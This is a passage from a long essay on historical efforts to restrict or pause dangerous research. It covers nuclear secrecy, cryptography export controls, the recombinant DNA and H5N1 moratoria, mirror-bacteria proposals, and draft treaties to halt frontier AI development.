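The magazine's claims for the article's political value are less convincing. Wellerstein reports that journalists received Morland's article with polite indifference and that many opponents of nuclear weapons thought it rash. Morland credits the campaign that followed with driving contractors out of the weapons business and closing the Rocky Flats plant near Denver. But the plant stopped production after federal agents raided it in 1989 over environmental crimes, which were largely unrelated to the bomb's design. The lawsuit probably taught the public more about nuclear secrecy than the diagrams did.

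### What precedent remains

The case set very little binding precedent. Warren had issued only a preliminary injunction, and no appeals court ruled on whether he was right. The magazine asked the appeals judges to decide whether the Atomic Energy Act was constitutional, warning that the government could otherwise start another case and drop it whenever it seemed likely to lose. The judges dismissed the appeal without deciding that question.

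Knoll thought the outcome would make future censorship harder. Richard Parker writes in Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry on the case that Warren's opinion still provides precedent. Later judges may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it. The born-secret rule therefore survives without a higher court having ruled on it. The government has not used the Act to stop a publisher since, and it brought no charges over the Hansen letter. Still, the episode showed that the government could block a magazine article for half a year with a case it might well have lost.

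### The warning to cryptographers

Cryptographers faced less direct pressure. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had once employed most of the country's experts on codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical method, now called RSA.

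In a toy example of the method, the recipient chooses two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with the number 3. To send the message 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient has used the primes to work out a private number, 7. Raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. The primes used in practice are hundreds of digits long, and nobody knew a practical way to recover them from their product. The security depends on keeping the primes secret, so publishing the method does not reveal messages and lets other experts look for flaws.

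In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published much of this cryptography research. He warned that its journals and a forthcoming symposium might break arms-export rules, which treated cryptographic information like munitions. The NSA said he had written as a private citizen, but MIT still stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper for several months while lawyers considered the matter. At the symposium, Hellman presented two papers in place of his graduate students, because Stanford's lawyers thought they could defend a tenured professor more easily.

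Meyer's letter had no legal force, but it delayed papers and put students at risk. In 1978 the Justice Department privately advised the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional as applied to researchers' own ideas about cryptography, but the State Department kept the rules. The same year, the Patent Office put secrecy orders on two cryptographic inventions, one of them by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and lifted both after protests. The House Committee on Government Operations (1980) connected these disputes with nuclear secrecy, covering secret patents, cryptography and Restricted Data in a single report.

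### Voluntary review by the National Security Agency

Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, wanted a compromise. In 1981 an American Council on Education study group recommended that researchers send their papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

This system was voluntary, like Breit's committee of 1940. But Breit's reviewers were physicists judging other physicists' work, whereas the NSA had an interest in keeping foreign codes weak. The agency often could not explain an objection without revealing what it knew, so an author had to accept the objection on trust or ignore it. Still, an expert reviewer might catch a danger that the author had missed.

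The agency objected to few papers, and one case showed how little power the system had to stop publication. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography. John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner, obtained a copy and posted it on the internet.

Some secrets in cryptography lasted longer. In 1974 IBM researchers discovered a powerful method of attacking codes. The NSA already knew about the method, and the researchers agreed to keep it secret. Nobody published it until 1990. British government mathematicians found the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974, but their work stayed secret until 1997. That secrecy held back the technology only briefly, because Americans rediscovered the ideas within a few years.

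### The Corson report and the Reagan directive

By 1982 the American government was worried that the Soviet Union was using open research to improve its weapons. That August the Defense Department had more than a hundred papers withdrawn from an engineering conference in San Diego. A month later a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell, reported that the Soviet Union was obtaining a great deal of American technology, but very little of it through universities and open scientific communication. The panel thought the United States would gain more by staying ahead than by hiding its research.

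Corson's panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it met four conditions. The table applies them to the neutron measurement of March 1939 and to Morland's article, although the panel had neither in mind.

| Condition for restricting research | Columbia's neutron count, 1939 | Morland's article, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| The technology is moving fast from basic science to use | Fast-moving, but a bomb was six years away | No, the design dated from 1951 |
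| It has direct military uses, or involves dual-use production methods | Probably, though nobody had shown that a bomb would work | Yes |
| The adversary would soon gain a significant military benefit | Some months' head start for Germany | Not the Soviet Union, which already had the bomb |
| No other source exists, or friendly sources are equally secure | No, the French could publish | Doubtful after Rudakov's disclosure |

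Neither case meets all four conditions. The last is especially useful because it depends on whether a restriction would keep the information from the adversary. But the panel, like Teller, was thinking about the Soviet Union, and the third answer might have been different for the countries that worried Bethe.

President Reagan adopted much of this approach in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It set a policy that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If security required control over federally funded research at universities and laboratories, officials were to classify it. They could not restrict unclassified work unless a statute allowed it. Researchers would therefore know in advance whether they could publish.

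The directive has large gaps. Its exception for statutes leaves the Atomic Energy Act and the export laws in force, and a president can replace a directive without asking Congress. The directive also defines fundamental research partly as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, so researchers who start withholding their results may lose its protection.

### Whether computer code is speech

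In the 1990s the dispute moved from papers to computer programs. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had developed an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper on it along with the source code, the human-readable form of the program. The State Department told him in effect that he needed an arms dealer's licence. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts his argument that the rules stopped him from teaching Snuffle or discussing it at conferences.

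He sued in 1995. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech, comparing it to other languages. Later that year she ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals court agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other. It objected that officials could refuse a licence almost at will and faced no firm deadline, and that applicants could not get a prompt review in court.

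This opinion is weaker authority than people often suppose, because the appeals court withdrew it in September 1999 when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a new appeal ruling. Mark and Scher write that the court had denied that object code, the form that machines run, is speech, but the majority left that question open.

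Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could export the printed textbook chapter containing the code, but needed a licence to export the same code electronically. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998 because he saw source code mainly as a device. In April 2000, an appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment does protect source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and that ruling still stands.

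But the judges in Junger's case added that code also performs tasks, so the government may regulate it under a less demanding test. The government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and restrict speech no more than that interest requires. The judges sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that test. A person can read a program to learn how it works or run it to encrypt a file, and restricting the second use almost inevitably restricts the first. Judges who consider controls on AI research face the same problem.

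The distinction between paper and disk also proved impractical. In 1997 supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, printed its source code in books and legally shipped them to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

### What happened when strong cryptography spread

In January 2000 the American government largely stopped requiring licences for publicly available encryption source code. Strong encryption soon protected online shopping and banking, and later the private messages of billions of people. In 2001 American courts began counting wiretaps that encountered encryption, and they did not record one that encryption had defeated until 2012. The number of defeated wiretaps then rose, and police complained that they could no longer read suspects' messages even with a warrant.

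Police and intelligence agencies found other ways to read encrypted messages. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards and obtain keys. In 2020 French and Dutch police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted telephone network that criminals favoured, and the messages led to thousands of arrests. These methods cost more than an ordinary wiretap, and intelligence agencies may have suffered losses that remain classified. The public record shows that agencies continued to obtain a great deal of information, but it can't show that the warnings of the 1970s were baseless.

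The old restrictions also caused harm. For much of the 1990s, companies could freely export only software with short encryption keys, often 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days with borrowed computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long. Programmers left support for weak export-grade encryption in their software long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers into using it, and that about a third of encrypted websites would accept it.

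## Temporary moratoria in biology

A moratorium on research makes sense only if people use the time to learn how dangerous the work is or to build safeguards.

Suppose a line of research has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, it brings 10 units of benefit, and if it is dangerous, it does 100 units of harm. Going ahead at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 units on average. A year's pause reduces the average by 1 unit because it delays the benefits. If people learn during the pause whether the research is dangerous, they can go ahead only if it is safe, and the average rises to 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 units. If they learn nothing, they go ahead anyway, and the average falls to 3.5 units. With these numbers, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of learning whether the research is dangerous is more than one in five.

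### The letter of 1974

By 1973 biologists could cut and join DNA from two organisms and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria that would copy it. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed one such experiment after colleagues objected. He had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. In 1973 scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and Berg chaired the committee that responded.

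In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, a committee of Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee feared that *E. coli* might pass the new genes to other bacteria and spread them among people, animals and plants. It asked only for caution in work with ordinary animal DNA.

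The eleven signers admitted that they were responding to "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. They wanted the halt to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. Their plan was better than the one Szilard's friends had made in 1939, which did not say who would decide when withheld papers were safe to print.

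Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the moratorium was "universally observed". It helped that few laboratories had the necessary enzymes and skills, and that most depended on government grants. The signers also included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique and had the most to gain from continuing. And nobody was selling products yet, whereas Joliot's team in 1939 had feared losing its funding to whoever published first.

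"Universally" can only refer to scientists who worked in the open. The Soviet Union was then expanding a secret biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering, and a voluntary moratorium provided no way to detect it.

### The Asilomar rules and their relaxation

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work on recombinant DNA should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

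| Level | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Hazards that researchers can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Ordinary clinical laboratory practice, such as wearing lab coats and not eating |
| Low risk | New organisms that are unlikely to be more harmful or harder to treat | Restricted entry, and safety cabinets for work that might create a spray |
| Moderate risk | A significant potential for disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, low air pressure to keep organisms in, and bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
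| High risk | Potentially severe disease or disruption | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste, and rigorously tested bacteria |

Participants were most encouraged by the idea of using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which they thought could make the work safer by many orders of magnitude. They still deferred experiments that used DNA from highly dangerous microbes, toxin genes, or more than ten litres of culture that could make harmful products. They wanted the rules to be strictest at the start and to change as knowledge grew.

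The pause had lasted about seven months, and in that time nobody had measured the hazard. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that little was known about whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside the laboratory, and that molecular biologists did not usually do the experiments needed to find out. The conference ended the general halt because its participants thought they could contain the new organisms. Most of the evidence that the organisms were fairly harmless came later, while researchers were working under containment rules.

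NIH made similar but somewhat stricter rules a condition of its grants in June 1976. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, needed more than a year to build a strain weak enough for the agency to certify. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. NIH scientists then put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found that the virus infected mice far less readily this way than in its natural form. The agency relaxed the rules in 1978 and several more times after that, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed special approval.

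The rules hampered some research. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to work in a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research site. The attempt failed because rat DNA had contaminated the material. Genentech, a company Boyer had co-founded, made human insulin first, using a synthetic gene that the strictest rules did not cover. James Watson, another signer of the 1974 letter, came to regret the whole episode.

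Watson was right that the feared hazard did not appear. It stayed absent after the rules were gone, so the safeguards cannot explain all of the good record. But nobody knew this in 1974, and a seven-month halt was a small sacrifice for the time to organise the precautions under which scientists found out. Some of those precautions lasted much longer than their designers expected. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the agency's nearly fifty-year-old guidelines with a policy covering all biological hazards, and to reduce administrative requirements for low-risk work.

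### Who was left out

Lawyers and journalists attended Asilomar, but most participants were scientists with a professional interest in resuming the research. The organisers kept biological warfare and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy complained about the scientists, "They were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected in 1976 that the public would bear the risk of an irreversible mistake, since "you cannot recall a new form of life".

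The scientists could answer that nobody else had noticed the problem, and that they had raised it against their own short-term interests. This justifies their calling the moratorium, but it is a weaker reason for letting them decide when to end it, because by then their interests and the public's might differ.

In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to review them. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH rules with a few extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977. The process took about as long as the scientists' 1974 pause. The residents' decision was close to the scientists' own, which is evidence against the fear that laypeople would forbid whatever they did not understand.

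### Whether some knowledge should not be sought

Discussion at Asilomar focused on accidents. Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist who became chancellor of the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 1977, thought this was too narrow. In a 1978 essay, "The Presumptions of Science", he asked whether some knowledge might be "inopportune", meaning that humanity would be better off without it for now. He argued that scientists assume both that investigating nature will not expose humanity to hidden dangers and that society can cope with whatever they discover.

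Sinsheimer gave three examples outside genetics. Easier ways to separate isotopes might let small groups make atomic bombs. Contact with a more advanced civilisation in space might demoralise humanity. Research on ageing might extend lives enough to upset the structure of society. On recombinant DNA, he worried that experimenters were mixing the genes of bacteria and higher organisms, which evolution seemed to have kept apart, perhaps to the benefit of both.

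In *Science* in 1977, Stanley Cohen rebutted the argument that natural barriers produced by evolution must be protective. He pointed out that evolution had also produced plague, smallpox and cancer, so it was no guide to what was safe. He and a colleague had found evidence that bacteria could join foreign DNA to their own without a biologist's help. However, a new combination could still be harmful even if nature sometimes makes similar ones.

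In *Limiting science*, David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped to organise Asilomar, accepted that society could regulate dangerous experiments and control technologies. But he objected to steering basic research away from a subject because people feared what they might learn. He argued that nobody can predict where basic research will lead, so a government that closed off one line of inquiry would also lose discoveries it had no reason to fear. The philosopher Carl Cohen argued in 1977 that a rule against any inquiry whose results someone might misuse would forbid nearly all inquiry.

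The discovery of fission supports Baltimore's argument, since in 1938 nobody could have identified Hahn and Strassmann's chemistry as a step towards a bomb. His argument works less well against Sinsheimer's example of isotope separation, because researchers looking for a cheaper way to enrich uranium know how the result could be used, and so do governments. Carl Cohen's point also allows for a short list of exceptions, which is roughly what Sinsheimer proposed.

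The case for stopping research is stronger for some items on that list than for others. Stopping research on ageing would lead to more deaths, and the social upheaval it is meant to prevent might never come and is something people could respond to if it did. Isotope separation is the best candidate for restriction, but no country is known to have built a bomb with the laser methods that worried people in the 1970s, while the older centrifuge spread to several. Even someone who accepts that some knowledge is inopportune may choose the wrong research to stop.

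### The H5N1 influenza papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each reported that a modified H5N1 bird flu virus could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The work showed that H5N1 could spread this way in mammals, which some virologists had doubted, but it also left two laboratories with viruses that might be able to start a pandemic.

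In December 2011 the NSABB, the government's advisory board on biosecurity, asked the two teams and the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. It had never made such a request before. Health laboratories watching for dangerous strains might need those details, so officials looked for a way to share them only with people who had a legitimate need. They did not find a workable one.

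Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full, after a delay. The teams revised their papers, and Fouchier made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. In March the board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's main findings. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export of sensitive technology and made him get a licence before sending it to *Science*. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

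Supporters of publication said the results would help health agencies recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Agencies have since used lists of such changes, drawn partly from these experiments, to assess viruses from birds and cattle, but it is harder to identify a decision that would have been different without the papers.

In January 2012 about 40 influenza scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, voluntarily agreed to stop work on making H5N1 more transmissible for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss it. They extended the pause and ended it after a year, saying that it had served its purpose, although those who depended on US funding had to wait for new funding rules. The pause gave officials time to write guidance on laboratory safety and the US government time to adopt a policy on dual-use research. But the people who wanted to do the experiments also decided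 when the discussion was over, and critics of the research were not persuaded.

### The American funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In 2014 government laboratories in the United States mishandled live anthrax and H5N1, and scientists from the Food and Drug Administration found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. Biologists use "gain of function" for any work that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and a great deal of that work is harmless. The pause initially affected about 20 projects, and NIH later exempted roughly half of them.

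The government intended to use the time to weigh the risks against the benefits, but published estimates of the risk differed widely. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby calculated that a year of work on a transmissible, virulent influenza virus in one laboratory had between a 0.01% and a 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. They multiplied this by the possible deaths to get between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier replied that, given his laboratory's precautions, an infection would spread from it less than once in 33 billion years, a rate more than three million times lower than their lowest estimate.

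Lipsitch and Inglesby based their estimate on accident records from many laboratories, most of which had weaker precautions than Fouchier's. Fouchier multiplied the chances that each of his precautions would fail. This gives a very small probability, but it is accurate only if the failures are independent, and the true probability is much higher if a single mistake can defeat several precautions at once. The accidents of 2014, which happened at respected institutions with written procedures, give some reason to distrust his method, but they don't establish that the risk at his laboratory was as high as Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated.

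The consultancy Gryphon Scientific produced a risk assessment of more than a thousand pages. It could compare the risks of different kinds of experiment but could not determine the absolute risk, because there was almost no good data on how often people in laboratories make mistakes. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them. The review panel worked in private and considered only a handful of projects in its first years. In 2018 it cleared work by Kawaoka and Fouchier, which the public learned about from *Science* the following year.

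The three-year pause therefore produced a procedure but no agreement about the danger. When a pause covers only certain projects, someone must also decide which ones. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not apply to bat coronavirus research it was funding in Wuhan through an American organisation. Members of Congress attacked that decision after the COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan. Whether the pandemic started in a laboratory or with infected animals is still disputed.

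### The 2025 order and its implementation

President Trump returned to the subject in an executive order on 5 May 2025. In response, NIH ended its support for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest until a new policy was in force, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine. The order gave officials 120 days to write the policy, but they took more than fourteen months.

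*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) replaces the earlier system of reviewing the riskiest research with a ban on federal funding for it. Research counts as dangerous if it aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and if it could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", which can include an information hazard. The outcomes include making an organism more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The last would rule out federal funding for work like the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus.

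Research that only might produce such an outcome can still receive funding if a new independent board decides that it falls outside the ban. Scientists whose work may have come under the ban must stop and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report this, they and their institutions can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the policy as the first explicit prohibition of its kind. The policy is less explicit than this suggests, because it has no list of forbidden organisms and a footnote requires readers to weigh possible medical benefits against the possible harm. Two careful scientists could weigh these differently and disagree about whether an experiment was forbidden.

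Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, expects it to discourage all infectious disease research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports a similar objection from the American Society for Microbiology, whose chief strategy officer would rather spend money on safer facilities and training than prohibit research that helps detect and treat disease.

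The suspended projects are some evidence for these critics' view. Huxiu reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remained on hold, and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis is a serious threat, so some scrutiny may be reasonable. But the main reason people gave for stopping gain-of-function research was the risk of a pandemic, and tuberculosis is unlikely to cause a sudden one.

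The policy also has a large gap, since privately funded research remains legal. Universities that take federal money must report such work each year, but Congress would have to act to stop it. The ban does not cover purely computational work unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern.

The suspension will end once the review board exists and the funding agencies have issued their own guidance, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue it. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page of regulatory news with entries up to the day before that deadline, still listed the research as paused. By then the suspension had lasted eighteen months, and many of the affected scientists had spent that time waiting to learn what the rules were.

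### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists tried to stop the development of mirror bacteria, which did not exist yet. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Many of these molecules come in two forms, like a left and a right hand. Almost all natural proteins are left-handed, and DNA is right-handed. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

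The group, which included two Nobel laureates according to ZME Science, argued in *Science* and in a report of nearly 300 pages that nobody should build a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules and might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that control ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. If it could also find enough food without handedness, it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The group thought making one was probably at least a decade away.

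This prediction is uncertain. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay published the same month, points out that mirror proteins have failed to trigger some immune responses in experiments, but that nobody has studied a mirror cell. Such a cell might be a much smaller threat than predicted, or impossible to make. But the potential harm is extreme, and the immediate loss from restraint is small because most of the expected benefits come from mirror molecules, which do not reproduce. A United Nations University brief rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high.

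The call has won wide support. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that participants in a 2025 conference marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary declared that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The American policy of July 2026 went furthest, denying federal money for the creation of mirror organisms because it counts as dangerous gain-of-function research. Huxiu notes that no government has yet passed a law against creating mirror life, and that scientists disagree about whether a ban is appropriate now.

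*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting early on legislation and treaties because they take so long. Acting early also helps because no company or laboratory yet depends on the technology it would have to give up. The same was true in 1949, when Oppenheimer's committee advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, but the government went ahead because it feared that a rival would build one. Governments have less reason to race for mirror bacteria, since a state that used them as a weapon would endanger its own survival.

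Deciding where to stop is harder. Some tools that would help chemists make mirror drugs would also bring a mirror cell closer, and a rule that forbids only the final step might take effect too late. The condition for resuming is also hard to meet. Researchers can test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules without making anything that reproduces, but they could hardly show that a living mirror bacterium was safe without having one. The proposed moratorium may therefore work as a ban unless early tests show that the fears were badly mistaken.

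### How the pauses ended

| Pause | Who decided | What ended it | What people gained from the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Biologists, through a National Academy committee | Agreement at Asilomar on graded containment | Safeguards, with most evidence about the hazard coming later |
| H5N1 transmission, 2012–13 | About 40 influenza researchers | The same researchers' decision | Safety guidance and a first American policy, but no agreement on the risk |
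| American funding, 2014–17 | The White House | A new review procedure | A long risk assessment and the procedure |
| American funding, since 2025 | The president, by order | Nothing by mid-November 2026 | A new policy, with agency guidance still to come |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Scientists, then funders and advisory bodies | Nothing yet | Early tests and discussion, before anyone can build one |

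The 1974 pause is the one people most often cite as a model, including some who want to pause AI research. It had an advantage over the influenza pauses because researchers who wanted to copy a gene did not need the bacteria carrying it to survive outside the laboratory. They could weaken the bacteria without harming their experiments, then continue working while they studied the hazard. A virologist studying how influenza becomes transmissible needs a virus that transmits, and so cannot remove the danger without losing what the experiment is meant to study. Better laboratories can lower the risk, but people still disagree about how often laboratories fail, and a pause of a few years did not settle that.

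Who made the decisions affected the outcome less than critics expected. Scientists ended their own pauses fairly quickly, but the residents of Cambridge reached much the same decision about recombinant DNA as the scientists had. Government pauses lasted longer without producing better evidence, partly because officials spent much of the time on procedure. The 2014 pause might have been more informative if the government had required laboratories to report every accident and near miss from the start, since the missing data on human error kept the two sides' risk estimates millions of times apart.

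## Proposals to pause or restrict frontier AI research

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable model available, earlier that month. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to pause. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company agreed and no government imposed a moratorium.

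In October 2025 the institute organised a statement that went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across almost all intellectual work. The ban would be lifted only once there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support (quoted in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Tens of thousands of people signed. The pause proposed in 2023 would have ended on schedule even if nobody had learned anything from it. The 2025 statement makes resumption depend on evidence, as the biologists' letter of 1974 did, but does not specify who would decide whether the consensus was broad enough.

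A call to pause AI can mean at least four different things.

| Proposal | Who imposes it | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company delays its own work | The company | A training run or a release, usually for weeks | Its other research, and everything its rivals do |
| A legal limit on training or on the growth of capabilities | One or more governments | Training above a set size, or progress above a set speed | Smaller models, and most research |
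| A ban on research toward superintelligence | States, by treaty | Large training runs and work on better general methods | Use of existing models, and AI for particular tasks |
| Secrecy for AI methods | Companies or a state | Publication | The research itself, in the organisations that already do it |

These proposals differ in whom they would slow. A company slows only itself by delaying its own training, but slows everyone else by keeping its methods secret. Someone can also support one proposal and oppose another. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but asks for laws that would limit its speed.

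### Why limits on chips would not be enough

The most detailed proposal for a halt is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable until development could continue safely, which might take decades. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with those two countries as its only initial members.

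The draft limits the training of AI models by the number of arithmetic operations used. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many.

Inspectors would enforce the limits by monitoring AI chips, which are expensive, specialised and made by only a few companies. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. That many chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

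These limits would weaken over time if algorithmic research continued, meaning work on better methods for building AI, as distinct from adding chips or data. Historically, such work has cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold each year. If a model takes N₀ operations today, an equally capable one will take

N(t) = N₀ / 3ᵗ

after t years. The number falls a hundredfold in log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2 years. By then, 16 unmonitored chips could do in a week what would take them two years now. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

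Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar jump could make the limits ineffective with little warning. A successful alternative to deep learning, the current method of training large networks on large amounts of data, could do the same if it needed far fewer chips.

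### What Article VIII would restrict

Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research as well. It covers four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or much cheaper to develop
- methods for training a model across many scattered computers, or for evading the limits on operations
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for more powerful or more efficient AI chips

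An international technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work if their government monitored it and let the body review it. Governments would have to prevent prohibited work by anyone in their territory, and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it themselves. The article thus combines a ban on research with censorship of its results.

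It allows and encourages AI research for specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. People could also keep using existing models.

The scope of the restriction is unclear. The article covers only research that would "materially advance" AI toward superintelligence or undermine verification, but the commentary says the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AIs more capable or more efficient to train. The commentary's definition would include a great deal of ordinary computer science that the article's would not.

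The exemption for applications has a similar problem. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 in a paper on machine translation, which looked like a specific application. A reviewer applying Article VIII that year might well have approved it. The technical body could redraw the categories as it learned more, and would have to because the field moves so fast. Researchers would then be unsure whether a project would stay legal until they finished it.

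Scher and colleagues cite the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons as a precedent but acknowledge that its constitutionality is unresolved. They also concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". The halt would end only after researchers had years of success in solving problems of alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to this, so the draft includes a version that would start with confidence-building measures and add restrictions in stages.

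### Checking that research has stopped

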